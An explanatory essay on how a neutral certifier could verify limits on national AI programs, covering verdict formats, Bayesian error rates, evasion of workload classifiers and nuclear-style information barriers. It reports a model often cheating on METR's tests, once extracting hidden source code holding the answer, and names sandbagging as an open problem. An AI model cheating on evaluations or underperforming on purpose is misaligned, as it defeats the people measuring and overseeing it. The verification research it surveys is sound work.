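# What a neutral certifier of a national AI program should report: pass/fail verdicts, graded confidence or detailed findings

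## What would a neutral certifier of a national AI program certify, and for whom?

A neutral certifier of a national AI program would be a third party that inspects how a state develops artificial intelligence (AI), compares what it finds with limits the state has accepted, and reports the result to other governments. No such body exists. The closest existing bodies work in arms control, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. Interest in an equivalent for AI has grown since 2025, as officials and AI companies have begun to discuss limits on the most advanced systems, but neither the United States nor China can see whether the other would keep to such limits.

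A neutral certifier inspects the AI program of a host state and belongs to neither the host nor its rivals. The states that receive its report are the recipients. The most important recipient is the rival that might otherwise act against the program, though the host's allies and the countries that supply its chips would also have an interest. The certifier checks claims, which are specific statements such as "no undeclared training run above a set amount of computation".

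Letting outsiders near a strategic technology has downsides, so a host needs a reason to do it. One reason is that a country gains nothing from restraint its rival cannot see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centers, quotes US Vice President Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and answered that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Wagman (2026) argues more generally in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained.

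Spying does not provide that confidence. Satellites show buildings and power lines, and intelligence services learn a good deal more, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that either gives a state reliable, continuing knowledge of what a rival's data centers compute. That requires the host's cooperation. The other reason to invite a certifier is fear of what a rival might do in secret.

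### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known statement of that fear is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It argues that a state that alone reached superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate all the others. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, beginning covertly, moving on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attacking data centers. Since every leading state is exposed to this, each has a reason not to race for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and both predicts and recommends it. It also treats the threat as leverage for inspection, since a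 state that wants to avoid sabotage gains by letting others check what it is building.

How seriously a host should take the threat is open to dispute. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. China must expect near-total disempowerment if the United States gets superintelligence alone (about 70% likely, in his view). China must then attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%). Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). The chance of all three is roughly one in four. These are one analyst's judgments, and nobody should rely on the exact figures. But the first two steps, which have a combined chance of about 42% on Delaney's numbers, are enough for an attack, so a host has reason to worry even if the third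 fails. He adds that the arrangement could last only with sound verification, because a state unsure of its rival's compliance feels pressure to break out first.

### The claims, from easy to hard

A certifier can reassure others only about claims it can check. Claims about hardware are the easiest, because AI chips are physical objects housed in large buildings that use a lot of power. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, all of which they think are feasible within about a year. They suggest that accredited third-party auditors could do some of the checking, a role close to a certifier's but narrower. Their subject is American export controls, though, so the methods cover chips sold abroad and not everything a rival owns or makes. Inspectors can count the chips in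 a declared building, but to confirm that a country has declared all its chips, they would also have to rule out undeclared buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reports that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That figure comes from a single analysis, which did not establish the smallest detectable size, and the survey notes that active concealment has not been studied enough.

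A certifier could next certify the amount of computation in a training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a US–China-led agreement that would cap this amount and use chip tracking to enforce the cap. Counting chips is no longer enough, because the certifier must know what the chips did. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. In the scheme they describe, equipment at the host's data center produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. The host later submits the real data, including code, to a neutral data center that both sides have built and inspected. The commitments prove that the data is the same, software there tests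 it against the rules, and only the result leaves the center.

A claim that only approved models are in use goes further, because now the content of the computation matters as well as its size. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples from a firm that builds such tools:

- a set of chips only runs finished models and does no training;
- the model on those chips is a specific one that has passed agreed tests;
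- training follows agreed code and data.

The second example also depends on the tests being good. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability when tested, among the open problems.

A certifier could also check the host's claim that it has secured its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. A rival has some reason to want this assurance, since stolen weights could end up with anyone. The certifier would first need a standard to measure against. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was still urging US agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights, and it wanted them tried out in a government facility. Strong security also keeps out saboteurs. Delaney notes that someone who favors the MAIM arrangement might advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that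 rivals can still observe the project and threaten it with something short of missiles. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A "pass" on this claim could therefore make the rival more nervous.

The hardest claim to certify is that the host has no program aimed at a decisive advantage, a lead so large that competitors are hopelessly outmatched militarily. This is what the rival wants to know. The claim concerns purpose, and the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence work and the armed forces. It also has no clear boundary. Delaney points out that a state could enlarge its training runs in small steps, none of them alarming in itself. Finally, the claim covers an entire country, so no number of clean inspections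 can rule out a hidden site that would disprove it.

So in practice, a certifier would check a claim narrower than the concern that prompted the inspection. Even if the certifier honestly and correctly reported a pass, the recipient would still have to judge how much that result reveals about the wider concern.

### One agreement, three ways to report on it

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defense and strategy, outlines an agreement between the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above a set quantity of computation on covered chips unless the state declares it in advance and accepts monitoring. National law would oblige laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, would receive narrowly specified records, compare them with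 chip inventories and ask for managed access (a visit under agreed restrictions) when it found a discrepancy. The two states would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. If a body that answered to neither state replaced the joint secretariat, it would be a neutral certifier with a clearly defined job.

This modest bargain gives warning without capping capability, which is part of its appeal, since both sides can keep developing AI and still avoid nasty surprises. But a state that believes its lead will become permanent has little reason to join, because warning helps the state that is behind. And better algorithms extract more capability from the same computation, so a run that complies with the threshold might still produce something the negotiators meant to catch. The article also treats the two states in isolation, although a real agreement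 would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services.

Suppose the certifier has spent six months checking the claim that one of the two states conducted no undeclared run above the threshold. It could report in three ways. The sample sentences and their figures are invented.

| Form of report | What the certifier states | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail verdict (also called a binary attestation) | Only whether the claim holds | "Pass: the host state conducted no undeclared training run above the threshold between January and June." |
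| Graded statement | How likely the claim is to hold, or how strong the evidence is, on a fixed scale | "It is very likely (90–95%) that the host state conducted no undeclared training run above the threshold between January and June." |
| Detailed report | What it examined, found and left unresolved, in confidence, to named states | "We examined records from 38 of 40 declared data centers; 37 matched the chip inventory, and an eleven-day gap in the log of one remains unexplained." |

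All three sentences could describe the same inspection. A reader of the first does not learn about the gap in the log, while a reader of the second might guess that something was missing. A reader of the third knows where to look and how many data centers the certifier could not examine. A military planner might also find that number useful, for different reasons. This illustrates the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also expose the host.

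The eleven-day gap also raises the problem of inconclusive results, where the certifier can neither confirm nor deny the claim. A graded scale can place such a result in the middle, and a detailed report can describe it. Under a strict pass/fail system, the certifier must either force a pass or a fail or decline to answer, and a frightened rival may take silence as grounds to attack.

Two of the three forms already appear in proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that would work on site and issue either a confidential report or a "simple compliance verdict". IFP describes a similar idea, in which a trusted AI system examines sensitive material, gives a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then wipes its memory. The graded form has less support, although Harack and colleagues list the level of certainty among the things states must bargain over, along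 with how much money and security they would give up, and how much delay they would accept, to raise it.

That bargaining has a precedent. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections offered reassurance, but they also offered a chance to spy. According to the War on the Rocks article, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

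### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The next round was set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

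The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. New American curbs on chip exports had come only days earlier. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). A certifier could do little to verify that promise, since Harack and colleagues put rules on AI-enabled weapons at the bottom of their scale, with "very limited" verifiability now and only "limited" after five years of work.

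None of these announced commitments provides for inspection. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Still, the incident channel would need some of the same parts as the reference case. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

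Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other scholars that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. It sorts the ways of checking them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity. IFP says more bluntly that none of the technologies is mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It wants a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, including a fully verifiable data center, and it wants Washington to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

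Some verification hardware is already being tested. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips that checks computations by rerunning them. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed where a government-funded team of attackers tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo and Lucid both have a commercial interest in the field's growth, so the published failures will be better evidence than their announcements.

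Almost all of this work concerns how to detect a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* says it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or how to respond to a detected breach.

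## How much should a rival state believe a pass or a fail?

A certifier will sometimes miss a real violation or fail a host that has kept to its limits, so a verdict should shift a rival's belief without settling the question. The size of the shift depends on the certifier's detection rate (the probability that a real violation produces a fail), its false-alarm rate (the probability that a compliant host receives a fail) and the prior probability (how likely the rival thought a violation was before the report arrived). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines the three.

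Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the host has carried out an undeclared training run. Suppose also that the certifier fails 90% of hosts that have done so and 5% of hosts that haven't, with both rates invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 hosts in this position, 200 would have broken the agreement, and the certifier would fail 180 of them and pass 20. It would fail 40 of the 800 compliant hosts and pass 760. Only 20 of the 780 passes go to violators, so a pass should lower the rival's estimate from 20% to about 2.6%. Of the 220 fails, 180 go to violators, so a fail should raise it to about 82%.

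With p for the prior probability, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the probability of a violation is:

- after a pass, p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]
- after a fail, pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

A less suspicious state should draw a different conclusion from the same fail. If an ally of the host initially puts the chance of a violation at 2%, then only 20 of the 1,000 hosts are violators, and the certifier fails 18 of them. It also fails 49 of the 980 compliant ones. The ally should therefore raise its estimate to 27% and conclude that the fail is probably a mistake, while the rival, reasoning just as correctly, concludes that the host is probably guilty. A state that starts at 60% should still put the chance of a violation at 14% after a pass.

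The prior depends partly on the inspections, though. A host that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat, so a rival has some reason to lower its estimate of the chance of cheating before the first report arrives.

### Sites the certifier never sees

The calculation assumed that every violation takes place somewhere the certifier looks. Suppose instead that half of all violations would happen at sites it never sees. It still catches 90% of the others, so its overall detection rate falls to 45%. Now 110 of the 200 violators pass, along with the same 760 compliant hosts, and a pass leaves the rival at 12.6%. (A false alarm at a declared site would catch a few of the hidden violators by luck, which would lower that figure by about half a point.)

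| Case | Prior | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, all sites in scope | 20% | 90% | 5% | 2.6% | 82% |
| Ally, all sites in scope | 2% | 90% | 5% | 0.2% | 27% |
| Rival, half of violations out of scope | 20% | 45% | 5% | 12.6% | 69% |

Better instruments would hardly help in the last case. Even if the certifier caught every violation at the sites it visits, a pass would leave the rival's estimate at 11.6%.

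A detection rate of one half may also be too high, because violators choose where to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into four checks: that the host's declared computations are what it claims, that they follow the rules, that its declared clusters have done nothing else on a large scale, and that it has no undeclared clusters. A rational violator will pick the check it is most likely to beat, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check. If the certifier had a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, its overall detection rate would be close to 20% however well it did on the other checks, and after a pass the rival should still put the chance of a violation at 17%. The paper allows for an exception when the weakest check is expensive to exploit, and building a secret data center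 certainly is.

For large AI programs, the search for undeclared sites looks like the weakest check. The 10,000-chip figure in *How to Catch a GPU* comes from software that looks for data centers in satellite images. In a sample of facilities that nobody had deliberately hidden, the software found every one above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s draw, and missed all four below that size. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them, though it expects the larger ones to be difficult to hide.

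Searching also produces false alarms. The same survey cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. A search method that wrongly flagged 5% of them would produce 17 to 66 false leads, perhaps while looking for one real site.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the few factories that make them to searching for secret buildings. This helps a lot with new chips, but the records of existing ones have gaps. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company. The paper guesses that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a US–China deal called Plan A, thinks investigators could track down 98.5%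 of existing chips, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports. That would still leave about 300,000 missing. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

These are judgments about how much a state could hide. To apply Bayes' rule, a rival needs the probability that a certifier would find it, which may vary with time. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably spot the construction, but the finished facility would be much harder to detect. A certifier that started work after construction would therefore be less likely to detect the facility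 than one that had watched it being built.

Claims about research are even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that covert AI research is more difficult to detect than past secret weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips.

### Error rates at the sites it does see

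Researchers have measured both kinds of error for one part of the job, telling whether a chip is training a model or doing other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to tell the two apart using readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use from the built-in sensors on nine types of Nvidia chip. It recognized 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

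They then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise. In the hardest test, the evader could study the previous version of the classifier and used a disguise that the new version had not seen. Detection fell to between 43% and 87%, but those failures involved training on a single chip. When training was spread over several chips, as any large run would be, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. These results assume that the host cannot falsify the sensor readings. Preventing that would take tamper-resistant hardware that engineers still have to build.

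Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped their own probe around a chip's power supply cables so that they didn't have to rely on the host's sensors. From five-second recordings, they could separate training, inference (the running of a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four disguises and caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth updates only a small set of added parameters and hides the updates among ordinary inference. They caught it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% after adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power each update causes. They designed the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the method would catch a new one. The experiment used only one H200 chip, in a laboratory. However, the disguises slowed training by 28–69%,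 so cheating would be slower even if it escaped detection.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that classifying chips by power use would be difficult against a determined state. The 2026 results are better than that judgment suggests, but in both studies the researchers acted as the cheater themselves, with far fewer resources than a government.

Rahman and Tajdari's rates also apply to half-minute stretches of a chip's activity, not to a whole country. A chip that ran for six months without ever training a model would produce about 525,000 such stretches, and a 3% false-alarm rate would flag some 16,000 of them. A certifier that failed a host for any flag would fail every host. The certifier would need a rule for turning millions of readings into one verdict, and the verdict's error rates would depend on that rule and on whether the mistakes cluster in particular kinds of work.

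Nobody has measured detection or false-alarm rates for verdicts on a whole country's AI program, or for searches for a site whose owner is actively hiding it. Nobody has measured them for whistleblower programs or staff interviews either, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of both unclear. The 90% and 5% in the worked example are therefore placeholders. A new certifier could get some real numbers by staging violations at a test facility and counting how many its inspectors caught, though staged violations would probably be easier to catch than real ones.

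### What a recipient needs besides the verdict

A rival that receives only the word "pass" cannot tell whether its estimate should be 2.6%, 12.6% or 17%. It has to guess, and a frightened government will probably guess high. So even if the findings stay secret, the certifier needs to publish its method, the scope of its inspection and its error rates. These mostly describe the certifier, so publishing them would do the host little harm. For scope, it would be enough to state that inspectors visited every declared data center and did not search for others.

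A certifier needs to be careful about publishing its method, because the details can help a cheat. When Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader access to the classifier's inner workings, some disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. A certifier could publish what kind of sensors it uses and how they performed in tests, but keep the software secret.

The certifier should also explain how it combined its checks, because a "pass" could mean 90% confidence in each check or 90% confidence in all of them together. Baker and colleagues mention 90% as a level of confidence that a verifier might accept. A certifier that was 90% sure of the host's compliance on each of their four checks would be only 66% sure of all four if the checks were independent, and possibly as little as 60% sure if they were not.

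In 1977 an advisory group gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) numerical goals for its nuclear safeguards, including a detection probability and a false-alarm probability. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) notes that the agency accepted these as provisional guidelines for planning, and that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals called for. A certifier's published error rate may therefore be only a goal, and a rival state should ask whether anyone has measured the actual rate.

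Rates also differ between sites. Cochran gives the example of a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, where the plutonium accounts are typically off by 0.5–1% of the amount handled. He calculates that at a pilot plant processing 80 tonnes of fuel a year, this gap comes to between a half and one "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly enough material to make a bomb. A clean finding there is weaker evidence than one at a site where inspectors can count sealed containers.

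Published reports can also become less detailed over time. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) complained that the IAEA's annual implementation report no longer showed whether inspectors had met their quantity and timeliness goals, although the guidelines still required inspectors to meet them. Readers could still see the agency's conclusion, but not how well its inspections supported it.

### Where the line falls

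Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough for a fail. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a chip is training, and its user chooses the cut-off. They expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms so that it misses less, and a cloud company to prefer the reverse. A rival state would likewise want a lower cut-off than the host would.

Suppose the certifier adopts the stricter line the rival wants, raising the detection rate to 97% and the false-alarm rate to 20%. With a prior of 20%, a pass then leaves a 0.9% chance of a violation, down from 2.6%. But a fail becomes much less informative, raising the estimate only to 55%, because the certifier now fails 160 compliant hosts along with 194 violators. A certifier could also set two lines and call results between them inconclusive, but that creates other dangers.

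A pass or fail also depends on the chosen limit. The rival worries about capability, but Scher and Thiergart call the size of a run only "sometimes a proxy" for risk, and Baker and colleagues warn that neither a cap on computation nor a benchmark score may fully capture the goal of preventing harmful capabilities. The proposals set different caps. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four, whose strict caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would violate two of them and stay under the cap in the other two, which would still require a license for it.

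Baker and colleagues note that a modest violation at declared sites and another at undeclared ones could also add up to a large one. They suggest setting the limit for each check at, for example, half the overall limit. That would catch more combined violations but also fail some hosts that were within the overall limit.

Measuring capability directly does not remove the difficulty. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon (METR 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts where it cheated gave 71 hours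 (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust.

If an agreement capped the time horizon at 50 hours, the same model, tested on the same tasks, would pass or fail depending on a scoring rule that the negotiators might never have discussed. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful certifiers could disagree even if they used the same rule.

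METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but a recipient who saw nothing else would not know that the main measurement had failed, or that some of the remaining evidence came from the company being evaluated.

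### Several passes in a row

If the certifier reports every six months, a rival will soon have a string of passes. How much the later passes add depends on why violators pass. If each miss is independent chance, every pass divides the odds of a violation by 9.5, and the rival's estimate falls from 20% to 2.6%, then 0.3%, then 0.03%. But if the misses happen because one violator in ten has a disguise that defeats the certifier's method, those violators will pass every time, and the second and third reports will leave the estimate at about 2.6%.

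Undeclared sites have the same effect. If half of the 200 violators among the 1,000 hosts operate where the certifier never looks, those 100 will pass as often as the 800 honest hosts. The rival's estimate of the chance that a host is a violator then can't fall below 11%, however many times that host passes.

A real certifier would probably be closer to the pessimistic case, because it would keep using the same sensors and software at the same list of sites. It could do better by changing its methods between reports. Once Rahman and Tajdari had retrained their classifier on a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, so a pass from an updated classifier should count for more than another pass from the old one. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including devices that tap the connections between chips, power sensors, whistleblowers and national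 intelligence. Two passes from different layers would be stronger evidence than two from the same layer. Each further verdict also reveals a little more about the host.

Old passes also lose some of their value as circumstances change. A clean record from years when cheating offered little advantage is weak evidence that a host is still complying once it believes it is months away from a decisive lead.

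False alarms accumulate as well. With a 5% rate and independent errors, a host that complies perfectly has a 40% chance of receiving at least one fail in ten reports, or five years. If the certifier inspects two compliant states, the chance that at least one receives a fail in that time is 64%. After five years, a record of passes may have lowered the rival's prior from 20% to about 2%, so a fail should raise its estimate only to 27%. A rival that instead raises its estimate to 82%, as it would have in the first year, will overestimate the chance of a violation threefold.

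## How can a yes-or-no verdict be issued without exposing the evidence, and what does it still give away?

A verdict is worth little unless the certifier, or its equipment, has examined the host's secrets, and a host will allow that only if nothing except the verdict gets out. Nuclear weapons scientists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, because a measurement that proves an object is a warhead usually also reveals something about its design. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, describes Field Test 34, a 1967 American exercise that counted the classified items exposed at each stage of a demonstration dismantlement. Later projects put an instrument between the inspector and the object.

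### A red or green light for plutonium

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran the Trilateral Initiative, which looked for a way to let IAEA inspectors check plutonium from weapons programs. The difficulty was that any radiation measurement good enough to be useful would itself be classified. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, therefore designed a system that hides its measurements and shows only a colored light. MacArthur, in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, describes how it works:

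1. The host places the item next to two detectors. One counts neutrons, and the other measures the energies of gamma rays.
2. A computer uses the readings to calculate properties of the plutonium. These results are classified.
3. The computer compares each result with a threshold that both sides have agreed and that is not secret.
4. A green light comes on if the results fit the host's declaration, and a red light if they don't.

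The detectors and the computer sit behind an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that keeps the secret measurements in and lets only the agreed output through. MacArthur recommends using as little secret data as possible and protecting it with several simple layers, so that no single failure can release a secret.

The system checks three attributes. The item must contain plutonium, the ratio of the plutonium's isotopes (variants of the element with different weights) must be below one threshold, and the plutonium's mass must be above another. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little of the isotope plutonium-240, so a low ratio is a sign that the material could come from a weapon.

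A green light reveals little only if the threshold is well below the actual amount. If a warhead contained 4 kilograms of plutonium (an invented figure), a green light at a threshold of 3.9 kilograms would reveal almost exactly how much it held. A threshold of 500 grams would reveal far less, but the host could then pass off a much smaller lump of plutonium as a warhead.

### The box that both sides must trust

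The inspector also has to trust that the green light came from a real measurement. A host could supply a box that turns green for anything, and an inspector could supply one with a hidden transmitter, so both sides need to trust the same equipment. For the inspector, establishing that trust is called the authentication problem. It gets harder as the barrier improves, because a better barrier leaves the inspector less to examine.

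MacArthur's partial answer is to run the system in two modes. In open mode, the instrument measures unclassified material and screens show all the data, so the inspector can check the pass/fail light against the numbers. In closed mode, it measures the secret item and shows only the light. A rigged system could give correct results in open mode and false ones in closed mode, so MacArthur wants the data-collection computers to work the same way in both modes. The system's design is also unclassified, so both sides can study it in full.

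Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built a working pass/fail system from a commercial neutron counter and tested it with the United Kingdom in 2011, 2013 and 2014. In full barrier mode, its screen shows only whether the mass is above or below an agreed amount, such as 500 grams. In the 2013 trials the instrument overestimated the mass by about 30%, for reasons that Kerr, Decman and colleagues had not identified when they published *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (2018). They corrected the results by rescaling them, which they could do because they knew the true masses and could see the numbers. An inspector who saw only the pass/fail result would not have noticed the error, and at a 500-gram threshold the uncorrected instrument would have passed anything heavier than about 385 grams.

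Kerr and colleagues left authentication for later, but suggested a way to start on it. The inspector picks two circuit boards at random from a stock, installs one in the instrument and takes the other home to test. If a host rigs five of ten boards, there is a 28% chance that a rigged board goes into the instrument while the inspector takes home a good one, and a 50% chance that the inspector takes home a rigged one. Rigging more or fewer boards makes the first outcome less likely. This assumes that a laboratory can recognize a rigged board, but researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

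### Comparing one warhead with another

Attributes describe a category, so any lump of plutonium that meets the thresholds passes. With a template, the instrument instead compares the item with a reference that both sides accept as a real warhead. A template is much harder to fool, but it needs a trustworthy reference and usually means storing a detailed secret record of it inside the equipment.

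Zero-knowledge methods try to remove the stored secret. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Princeton researchers proposed applying it to warheads, and a group at MIT developed another version. Marleau (2025), in the final report on a detector called COGNIZANT, explains that in both methods the host and inspector can safely look at the final measurement together, but the host still has to hide part of the instrument from the inspector. In the Princeton method, that part is a negative image of the warhead, which the host loads into the detector beforehand. In the MIT method, it is a set of metal foils whose thicknesses encrypt a measurement.

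Marleau's own project, at Sandia National Laboratories, avoids this by measuring two items at once. They stand on opposite sides of a detector surrounded by a rotating mask. The pattern of holes on one half of the mask is the inverse of that on the other, so whatever the mask blocks from one item, it lets through from the other. If the items are identical, the total count stays constant as the mask turns, apart from random noise, which contains no design information. If they differ, the count rises and falls. The inspector needs a trusted warhead for only one comparison, after which each matching item can serve as the reference for the next.

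In August 2025 the team tested neutron and gamma-ray versions at Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant, on two objects that resemble warheads but contain no high explosives or electronics. Both versions could tell a matching pair from a mismatched one. That is a strong result for such simple equipment, although the plan allowed the team to measure one object twice for the matching case if it couldn't get two identical objects.

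The method also leaks a little information. The detector has some width, so the count varies slightly as the edge of a hole passes across it, and the variation depends on the item's design. One short measurement reveals almost nothing, but Marleau warns that an inspector who saved the data from many measurements could extract sensitive information.

### The same idea in a data center

Claims about AI divide in a similar way. Checking a cap on the size of a training run is like checking an attribute, because the certifier compares a secret number with a public threshold. Checking that a cluster runs only approved models is like matching a template. This is easier than with warheads, because copies of a file can be exactly identical, so a certifier can compare their hashes, the short strings that serve as cryptographic commitments.

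A June 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) builds a whole inspection system on this. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the hardest case, in which the verifier is a rival government and both sides have the best hackers in the world. His system works as follows:

1. Taps on the network cables copy the traffic in and out of a group of AI servers, compute hashes of it, and send only the hashes to the verifier.
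2. A splitter in the optical fiber gives the host an identical copy of whatever the taps send. The host recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else went out, and keeps the original data.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the host to produce the data behind them.
4. The host feeds that data into an isolated evaluation environment, a small group of computers inside its own facility that can communicate with the outside only through monitored links. The computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation to see whether it gives the recorded output, and test it against the agreed rules.
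5. The computers compare their conclusions. If they agree, a result leaves in a format that both sides fixed in advance. For a clean sample, that can be just a list of the hashes in the challenge. For a violation, it can be the hashes of the suspicious data.

Cankaya addresses the authentication problem with an evaluation environment that contains at least three computers from separate supply chains, one that the host trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each side needs to trust only its own computer. He avoids relying on a single device that both sides trust because he thinks nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical components, such as a splitter made from two fused strands of glass, which either side can examine under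 a microscope. A neutral certifier could supply the third computer, or it could take the verifier's place, keep the hashes and pass only the verdict to the rival.

If the host can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the host may have lied about the computation or the equipment may have malfunctioned, and someone has to investigate. If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the environment, and that also leads to an investigation.

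Because the verifier samples at random, the evaluation environment handles only a small fraction of the host's data. After 3,000 clean samples, a verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data center is. In Harack and colleagues' scheme, the samples travel to a neutral data center that both sides oversee. Cankaya prefers to keep them in the host's facility, so that secrets don't leave even in encrypted form. But each monitored facility would then need its own evaluation environment, and each environment is another place where something could leak.

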